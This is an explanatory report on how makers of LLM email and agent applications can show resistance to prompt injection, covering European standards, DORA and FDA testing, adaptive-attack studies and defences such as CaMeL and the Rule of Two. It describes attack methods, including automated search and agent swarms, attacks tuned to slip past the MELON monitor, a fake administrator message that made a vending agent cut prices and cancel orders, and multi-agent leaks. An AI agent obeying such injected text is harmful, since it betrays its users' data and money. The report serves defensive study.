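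The draft, prEN 18282, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) carries a warning that it isn't a European Standard and may change without notice, so following it doesn't yet give a maker a legal presumption of conformity. The draft is written for high-risk systems, but makers of other applications can also use it.

Free samples of the draft contain its introduction, scope and many of its definitions, but only the headings of the clauses on testing and documentation. The actual requirements are available only in the full text. The contents list in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from Germany's standards body, DIN, includes adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, "composite and red-team testing", acceptance criteria, and the documentation of tests. A maker that followed such a standard would have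 to consider questions that Annex IV leaves open.

The page numbers suggest that the treatment is short. In the CEN-CENELEC version, the clause on red-team testing starts on the same page as the acceptance criteria and the next chapter, which leaves room for a few paragraphs at most. Threats specific to generative models, including language models, take up about a page.

The definitions are clearer than the Act's and cover both direct and indirect prompt injection. The definition of data poisoning extends to data the application retrieves while in use, so a manipulated CV might count as both prompt injection and data poisoning. Confidentiality attacks include extracting system prompts. If these definitions are kept, a maker could hardly argue that prompt injection lies outside Article 15.

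The draft standard covers only AI-specific weaknesses and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An assistant could therefore meet it and still have the access faults that NVIDIA's red team kept finding, unless the maker also followed those other standards.

The introduction acknowledges that no set of measures removes every risk, and the draft offers no "guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the maker can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A company that rents its model will probably do this often.

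### What ETSI asks for

EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), is a finished European standard that covers AI security more generally. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. It applies to AI models and systems whether or not they are high-risk. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to follow it, but a customer can make it a contract term.

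In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard divides most of the work between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy it in their own organisation. One company can be both. In the running example, the model provider and the assistant's maker are developers, and the catering firm is probably a system operator.

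| Topic | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment | Developers share the findings with operators |
| Before deployment | Operators test the system, with the developers' support | Both use independent security testers with relevant skills |
| Using somebody else's model | Developers and operators run its evaluations again | |
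| After a major update | | Developers test the system as if it were a new version |
| Threats that developers can't resolve | Developers tell operators, who tell users | The message describes the risk, its impact and what to do |

The requirement to test before deployment would surprise most catering firms. Few have anyone who could attack an email assistant, so they would depend on the maker for help. The maker could supply a test mailbox, a set of harmless trial emails and a list of what should happen to each one.

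The duty to pass on unresolved threats matters more for prompt injection than for most software faults, because developers don't expect to fix it completely. Under the ETSI standard, the model provider has to warn the application maker, who has to warn the catering firm, which has to warn its employees. ETSI also recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts, which would help an investigator connect a leak with the prompt in use that day.

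ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to make their systems withstand adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify how many attacks to try, what the attacker should know or what attack success rate is acceptable. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, contains guidance on checking conformity. A maker that claims to meet the standard is therefore telling customers that it tested its application, but they still have to ask how it did so.

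### Regimes in which test results already reach an authority

Banks and medical device makers already give authorities evidence from security tests. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), selected financial companies let testers attack their live systems. In the United States, manufacturers of connected medical devices must send security documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device.

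| | AI Act, hiring feature | DORA test | FDA submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Application maker | Financial company and its testers | Device manufacturer |
| Who settles the scope | The maker | The company proposes it and the authority approves it | The manufacturer, following FDA guidance |
| When the authority sees results | On request | After each test | Before sale |
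| What the authority issues | Nothing before release | An attestation that the test followed the rules | Permission to sell, or a refusal |

### Threat-led penetration testing under DORA

DORA has applied since January 2025. Under its Article 26, authorities choose the companies that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, a penetration test modelled on the attackers the company is likely to face. They normally repeat it at least every three years. The exercise runs as follows:

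1. The company proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the scope.
2. Specialists in threat intelligence describe who would attack this company and how.
3. Testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the company knows about the test.
4. Testers and defenders compare their records and go through the attacks together.
5. The company sends the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for repairs and documents showing that the test followed the rules.
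6. The authority issues an attestation, which authorities in other EU countries can recognise.

A bank might use the email assistant to handle customers' payment instructions. If the bank and the authority include that function in the test's scope, the testers could send a malicious invoice to the real assistant, with the bank's own permissions, filters and staff in place. They could combine it with a stolen password or a phone call. Unlike a maker's test on a copy with invented mailboxes, this would show whether the attack works in the bank's real setup and whether anybody notices.

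When an outside technology service supports a critical function, DORA requires the bank's contract to oblige the supplier to cooperate with these tests, so the assistant's maker could not decline to take part. The model provider may be harder to involve because its contract is with the maker rather than the bank.

The test would provide little evidence of how often an attack works. Testers trying to stay unnoticed won't send the same invoice 300 times. They look for one route to the target and move on once they find it. A report that they reached the payment system through the assistant shows that the attack is possible. If they got in another way, they may never have tried the assistant, so the lack of findings about it isn't evidence that it is safe.

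Three years is also a long time for a model-based application, which may change its model several times in that period. The attestation confirms only that the bank ran the test properly. A bank with severe findings can receive one, so a supplier that quotes its customer's attestation as proof of security is misusing it.

### Security submissions to the FDA

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of connected devices to submit security information with their applications. They must provide a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, evidence of processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and a software bill of materials (a list of the device's software components).

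The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers submit evidence from tests of the security requirements and of each measure against a known threat, from searches for vulnerabilities (including with malformed input) and from penetration testing. The penetration test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. If an outside company did the test, the manufacturer should submit the original report. The manufacturer should also assess each finding and explain any decision to postpone a repair. The guidance is much more specific than Annex IV, although it isn't binding in itself.

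A hospital application might read referral letters and suggest how urgently to see each patient. If it counts as a medical device and connects to the internet, the FDA would see a test report before any hospital could buy it. The reviewer could ask who attacked the application, for how long and what they found, and could withhold permission to sell it until the answers were good enough.

Some standard tests would still miss the most likely attack, which is prompt injection through an instruction hidden in a referral letter. Testing with malformed input finds programs that crash on damaged files, but a letter with a hidden instruction is a valid file. A software bill of materials might list the model and its version, but it would not show how the model treats instructions in a letter. The manufacturer would have to include prompt injection in its threat model before anyone tested for it. The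 FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asked manufacturers to consider threats such as data poisoning and model evasion, so a reviewer has grounds to ask about prompt injection too.

The submission describes the device at the time of review. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA on a plan for certain later changes, much like the planned changes in Annex IV. If the manufacturer uses a model hosted by a provider and the provider withdraws the approved version, it may have to test the replacement and return to the FDA while hospitals wait. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own servers, which also lets its testers examine the parameters.

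## What changes when the attacker knows the whole system?

The attacker in the maker's test plan can buy a subscription to the email assistant and practise on it, but can't see the catering firm's mailbox. A better-informed attacker might also know the mail filter's rules or have a copy of the model. A full-knowledge attacker knows the system's design and defences and, in the strictest case, the model's parameters.

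### What an attacker can know

| Knowledge | How someone could get it | What it adds to an attack on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The application's design | A subscription, the manual, a former employee | The tools' names and the requests that employees usually make |
| Its defences | A published paper, a leak, trial and error | Invoices written to get past this particular filter |
| The model's output scores | A programming interface that returns them | A sign of whether a failed invoice came close |
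| The model's parameters | Downloading an open model, or theft | Calculations of which changes to the text would help |

Output scores are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. If a change to the invoice raises the probability that the model calls the sending tool from 0.1% to 5%, the attack still usually fails, but the attacker now knows that the change helped and can build on it.

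An attacker can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Someone who downloads an open model has its parameters but may know nothing about the filter a company has put in front of it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

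Security engineers assume the attacker knows the whole system because designs are hard to keep secret. An attacker can bribe staff, steal a device and take it apart, or study the software while it runs. A key is small and easy to change after a leak, but replacing a whole design is slow and expensive.

The email assistant's maker can replace passwords and access tokens quickly, so they are like keys. The filter's rules and the developer's instructions are part of the design and are harder to replace. The model's parameters are harder still to replace, and many other products may depend on them. The maker doesn't have to publish any of this, and secrecy may slow an attacker down. But if the assistant is safe only while nobody knows the filter's rules, one leak could expose every customer.

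### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organisations. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with old attacks or general attack programs on a small budget.

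Every attack in the study repeats the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers used four families of attack:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the model's parameters to calculate which tokens to replace.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it for better scores. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper on each defence.
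- **Search** has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target for each task.
- **Human red teaming** relies on people's own ideas, which the researchers collected through an online competition.

They also distinguish three levels of access to the model: its text output alone, its output scores as well, or everything, including the parameters. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used gradients, which are calculated from the parameters, against only one defence, because gradient attacks are still unreliable on text, where a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. The attacks that broke most of the defences therefore did not use gradients.

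| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers keep the model on the user's task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for malicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
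| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether text has redirected the model | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, and the others against prompt injection. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. Spotlighting made almost no difference to a determined attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically needed 13 queries to find a working attack without Spotlighting and 14 with it.

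The rates were lower on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. With no defence added, AgentDojo's own fixed attack never succeeded against that model, but the search succeeded on 75% of the tasks. With a defence in place, the search succeeded on 47% to 81%, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

### People against the search program

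More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They attacked simulated AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The organisers didn't tell them that a defence might be running.

The participants and the search program had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. But hundreds of people had more chances to succeed than a single run of the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

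Most individual attempts failed. On the task used to test MELON, for example, the defence cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4% of submissions. MELON seems to have made the attack much harder for the average participant, but participants still made 69 successful injections against it. Attacks succeeded more often with some other defences than with no defence, so rates from a single task are noisy.

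### How far these results reach

Nasr and colleagues generally followed each developer's own test procedure, so the benchmarks, models and attacks differ, and the rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences. For example, PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98% come from different tasks and attack methods.

A defence can also look robust because it makes the product less useful. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

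The study left out defences that make an agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their design would have blocked the attack in most of the selected tasks. The results are therefore not evidence against these defences. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack existed. They didn't study what it would cost a criminal.

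The results repeat an older pattern from research on image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and for years researchers published defences that others soon broke with variants of known attacks. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't help for long. Generating new attacks throughout training made classifiers meaningfully robust, but only to the kinds of change used. Computers were much better than people at attacking image classifiers, whereas in 2025 people were still often better at attacking language models.

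### "Our team did not break it"

Suppose the maker's testers can't break the latest version of the assistant, and the maker tells the catering firm that an informed attacker will fail too. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- **Knowledge:** the testers knew, and used, everything that the attacker will know.
- **Effort:** they had at least as much skill, time and computing power.
- **Coverage:** they tried every kind of attack that could work.

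The knowledge premise looks the safest, because the maker's own staff know the product better than most outsiders. But they also have to use that knowledge, and tests of the MELON defence show how much this can matter. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from injected text, and MELON flags it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON works. With the paper and the code, it produced attacks that behaved harmlessly whenever the agent was summarising, and success rose to 95%.

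An attacker can also benefit from reading the reasoning a model produces before it answers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without access to its reasoning. The model resisted in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when the attacker could read it. If the assistant's maker tests with the reasoning hidden and later displays it, the old result no longer applies.

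The assumption about effort is weaker. According to OpenAI, CAISI found flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past the protections about half the time. If CAISI had stopped after its first assessment, it would have reported the flaws as harmless.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of effort more systematically. Their attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each agent gets 20 tries, so the whole swarm gets 320. They ran the swarm on 100 simulated scenarios, first with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacking model and then with Google's more capable Gemini 4 Argon. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted every try.

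| Model under attack | 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Argon attacks, 150 tries | Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

A team that attacked Argon with 3.8 Flash would have had no successes in 100 scenarios with 150 tries at each. From that result, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 3% of scenarios. (A second comparison in the paper puts Argon's resistance to this attacker at 99.1%, so the team might have had one success.) A stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of tries, and in 34% with 320. In Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks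 would succeed against Argon was 2.3%. The scenarios are different, but a buyer who saw only that figure could not tell how Argon holds up after 300 tries.

No team can fully check the coverage premise, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that no attacker with a given amount of computing power will succeed, but there is no comparable proof for a language model's response to an invoice. Testers can only sample, and their samples may have gaps. *PIPETTE* and *PIArena* (2026) both found signs of such gaps. In *PIPETTE*, automated attackers kept reusing a few tricks. In *PIArena*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others, and an attack that adapted its strategy did much better than fixed attacks against nearly all the defences.

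Even very large tests can miss weaknesses, as happened with GPT-5.6. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) ran the human attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's dataset against the model, and none succeeded once they had corrected a grading error. But when OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks that Gray Swan had collected in 2026, 27% succeeded within 15 tries. New scenarios may explain part of the difference, but a company that relied on the old collection would not have known that the newer attacks could succeed.

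Without these premises, the maker can still report what its testers tried, what they knew and how long they spent. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### What real attackers lack

A company can reasonably reply that most criminals don't have Google DeepMind's advantages. A real attacker may not know the names of the assistant's tools or what else is in the mailbox, and Dziemian and colleagues note that finding out would take separate reconnaissance. Rate limits can slow repeated attempts, and each failed attempt risks discovery. A criminal who wants money from a catering firm may find it easier to send an ordinary fake invoice to a person. The small number of recorded incidents is consistent with this reply.

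Attackers don't always use the best methods available. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but only 5.2% of users automated anything. People who write attack programs may be more skilled to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of automation alone.

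These obstacles also make weak defences worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, though skilled attackers get past them.

Rate limits and watchful employees protect only the live system, and an attacker can practise elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this on a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. They gave their attacker, GPT-Red, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but not full knowledge of the underlying model or software. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine with a message that claimed to come from a trusted administrator. It cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, made the agent order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

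An attacker who buys a subscription to the email assistant can test attacks on the real product, which is better than a simulation. They can try hundreds of invoices on their own account and send the catering firm only the one that works. One firm may not be worth that much trouble, but the same invoice could work on the maker's other customers.

The reply therefore supports the claim that few attackers will try very hard against this firm, but not the claim that an attacker who tries hard will fail. The maker would need different evidence for each claim. For the first, it should find out how many practice attacks a subscriber can run before anybody notices.

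### Is the Arena's rate an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call the Arena's attack success rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants knew more than most real attackers would. But the participants didn't have the full definitions of the tools, the output scores or the parameters, and they had only three weeks.

The Arena's own data are evidence against the claim. The published rates average good and bad attempts, but a real attacker can keep using the best attack. When the organisers reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Someone who has one of those attacks therefore has a chance of success closer to 50% than to the 0.5% published for Claude Opus 4.5.

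In a more direct test, Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the Arena's scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the models in the competition. They trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the original content that the attack will replace. It can query the target a limited number of times and sometimes gets a full record of what the target did, along with output scores, but it never has access to the target's parameters.

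According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers on 13%. The 13% is probably the average success rate of the human attacks. It can't be the share of scenarios that people broke at least once, because in the Arena they broke at least 35% of the scenarios on every model, including GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-Red and the best people is therefore likely smaller than it looks.

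Even so, an attacker without the parameters got the target to misbehave in most of these scenarios, so the Arena's rates can't be an upper bound on what any single-turn attacker could do. But the Arena's participants would probably have done worse with less information, so the rates may overstate what those participants could do to a real product.

Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. A team that replaced its human testers with such a program could therefore do more testing but lose some coverage.

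### Defences tested adaptively in 2026

Some newer models resist attacks much better than those of 2025. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the rebuilt Arena, where the model ran without the extra safeguards of a finished product. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

Argon's 66% after 320 tries is the best result in Kurakin and colleagues' comparison, and Google switched off the defences outside the model for the test. The attacker's goals were harmless. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source when its training to refuse dangerous actions doesn't help it. Argon might therefore resist an attempt to steal a payroll file more often than it resisted these requests.

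But most of the tests didn't let the attacker learn from one scenario to the next. The swarm usually started with a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When Argon started with an empty list and added each success to it, 3.8 Flash resisted in 5% of scenarios, down from 34%. A real attacker who studies one product for months would learn in the same way.

Kurakin and colleagues ran one smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on. A version of their attacker that used GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. An existing open-source attack broke it in 2. The low numbers are encouraging, but 25 tries is not many, and Argon was a much stronger attacker than GLM-5.3 in the other tests.

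Checks in ordinary program code have also survived some adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each response before the user saw it was the only defence that held, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. For the email assistant, a similar check could stop payroll data from appearing in a reply. It wouldn't detect a false invoice total or retrieve a file that the sending tool had already sent.

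*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every tool call against fixed rules outside the model. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard ones may simply be a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues used one attack template, averaged the results over three runs, and tested only Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model. They didn't try a stronger attack that uses the model's parameters. They call the result consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to get around, but they don't claim to have shown this. They argue that defences of this kind still lack the independent adaptive testing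 that broke the 12 defences in 2025.

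## What can support assurance beyond red teaming?

Progent blocks a forbidden tool call whether or not the model has detected the attack behind it. A maker that adds such a check no longer has to claim that the model will never be fooled, which no team can fully test because it covers every text an attacker could write. It can claim instead that a fooled model cannot send the payroll file outside the firm. That claim covers one action and the few routes by which a file can leave, so engineers can list those routes, read the code that guards them and test each one.

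The second claim guarantees less, because a fooled model could still misreport an invoice or delete an email. But it can hold against an attacker who knows the whole system, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, because it assumes the attacker controls what the model writes.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for one limited job.

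### Limits outside the model

An instruction such as "never send payroll data" does not support the second claim because, as NVIDIA's testers found, a manipulated model may not follow it. The limit has to be enforced in ordinary program code or in the computer and network settings.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. The email assistant normally has all of the employee's access, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. To forward the invoice, the assistant only has to read the supplier's messages and send one email to accounts. If the application gives it no other access during that request, a hijacked model cannot retrieve a payroll file and send it.

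Isolation keeps a hijacked part of the application away from the rest. The maker could open attachments in a sandbox, a closed environment with no passwords or other files. But a sandbox doesn't control its output. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent writes code to analyse a company's database. Running the code in a sandbox protects the company's other systems, but the agent can still reveal data in its charts and answers.

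Restricting outbound connections closes routes for data to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting an agent open only web addresses that came from a trusted source, not ones it constructed itself. That would block the image link used in EchoLeak, which got past a list of permitted sites.

Approval means that a person must agree to an action before the assistant takes it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting messages to coworkers, even though these don't leave the firm, because an attacker could have the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous. They also note that checking a draft is much easier on a desktop screen than by voice, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

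### The Rule of Two applied to email

Meta's rule lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three risky properties in one session. Meta works through the example of an email agent, which the maker could redesign in three ways:

- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. The catering firm might trust the wine supplier, but somebody who took over the supplier's account could still attack.
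- The assistant has no access to private data. This suits a test system but defeats the purpose of a mailbox assistant.
- The assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This suits the invoice request best, because the accounts department is a known recipient.

An agent can also change its properties partway through a session if the change is one-way. For example, it could research on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent false information in an answer, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

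### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to separate untrusted text from an agent's decisions. Most of them leave an attacker some influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text in a document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which doesn't read the document |
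| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any documents | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads documents without tools. The planner handles the results without seeing them | Falsify those results |
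| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any documents are open | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, because this pattern mainly guards against the user's prompt |

In one of their examples, which is close to the catering firm's request, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a malicious file that gets counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same by sending a real one.

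"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" found that, for an email assistant that also writes replies, planning in advance and the dual LLM pattern both leave the contents of messages open to manipulation. It recommends combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with rules about where data may go. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it improves on the dual LLM pattern, which he had proposed himself. The request to forward the latest invoice to accounts with a note of the total would go through four steps:

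1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, gets the total and sends both to accounts.
2. The program gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for the total as a number. A hidden instruction can fool this model, but all the model can do is return a value.
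3. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it. It marks the total as coming from the invoice, along with anything calculated from the total.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The accounts department's address came from the employee, so the email goes out. If the program had taken the address from the invoice, the interpreter could block the email or ask the employee first.

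The planning model is never given the invoice, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step that opens the payroll file. The last two steps repair a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. If the employee asks the assistant to send a document to the address given in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can receive the document by changing the address, without adding a step.

The planning model does read the tool descriptions, however. If a tool's supplier hid an instruction in one, CaMeL would treat it as trusted.

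### What tests of CaMeL found

In passages that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo but that prompt injection is not fully solved. Later tests support both statements.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the AgentDojo benchmark to systems in which one agent passes work to others. The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked cases each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without the CaMeL defence and 0.2% when every agent used it. Nearly all of the drop came from GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its result doesn't show whether the defence works. The researchers, who include one of CaMeL's developers, switched off its policies, so they tested whether an injection can add tool calls but not whether the policies stop data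 from going to the wrong place.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds, using only its record of which ones had worked. PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did. The attacker didn't know which defence it faced, so an attacker with full knowledge of the defence might do better.

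*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policies halves the share of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking environment. A buyer should therefore check that a vendor's figures for security and usefulness come from the same settings. CaMeL was also significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences in the *ToolFence* (2026) tests, because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

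### When one agent passes work to another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with one agent to coordinate, one to handle the database and one to send messages. A user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

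The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated this text as untrusted, and their programs did not change. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the hidden text and added an email to the outside address. All the attacks that still succeeded in the AgentDojo tests worked this way.

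One solution is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinating agent instructs the messaging agent to send "the provided content" and passes the content in a sealed variable that the planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With this change, no attack succeeded in any of the 949 cases on any model, although the 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate extends up to 0.4%.

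If the email assistant starts sending tasks to a calendar agent, the assistant's maker has to test what passes between the two, because it can't rely on separate test reports for each.

### What the guarantees leave open

A false value can do damage even if it adds no step to the plan. The wine supplier's invoice could still make the second model return a false total, and CaMeL would send that total to accounts as planned.

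Malicious text can also influence which of its existing steps a program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent's plan has to cover many situations, such as a cookie notice that the agent must close before it can read a page. When the researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent followed its plan, clicked on the notice and went to the attacker's website.

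CaMeL's resistance to reworded attacks depends on correct policies, as Ma and colleagues point out. A policy that lets the assistant send anything to "known contacts" might seem reasonable, but it would also cover the wine supplier, who is a known contact. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

Software that tracks which data is secret can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that when a secret determines whether a program changes a value, CaMeL marks the value as secret only if the program changes it. An unchanged value can also reveal the secret, but CaMeL still treats it as public.

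CaMeL also has a side channel, a way for information to leak outside the normal output. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can make the program repeat may learn the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time.

Garby and colleagues built an agent with computer-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks data correctly. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in a banking environment. These proofs greatly reduce the risk of bugs in the interpreter, but they can't show that a company using the agent has marked its payroll folder as secret.

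Finally, CaMeL's developers warn that users who get too many approval requests from the assistant may start saying yes to everything. Experts can make this kind of mistake too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

### An assurance case for the email assistant

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the assumptions. A good one also lists what would defeat the claim. Engineers write similar cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

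The maker's record of the payroll finding isn't enough for such a case. The second fix held only attachments sent to new outside addresses, so payroll figures could still leave in the text of a message, in an attachment to a known address, or through a link or image in the reply. The maker therefore widens the rule to cover every message to an outside address and makes the assistant display its replies as plain text. Both the record and the case below are invented.

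| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
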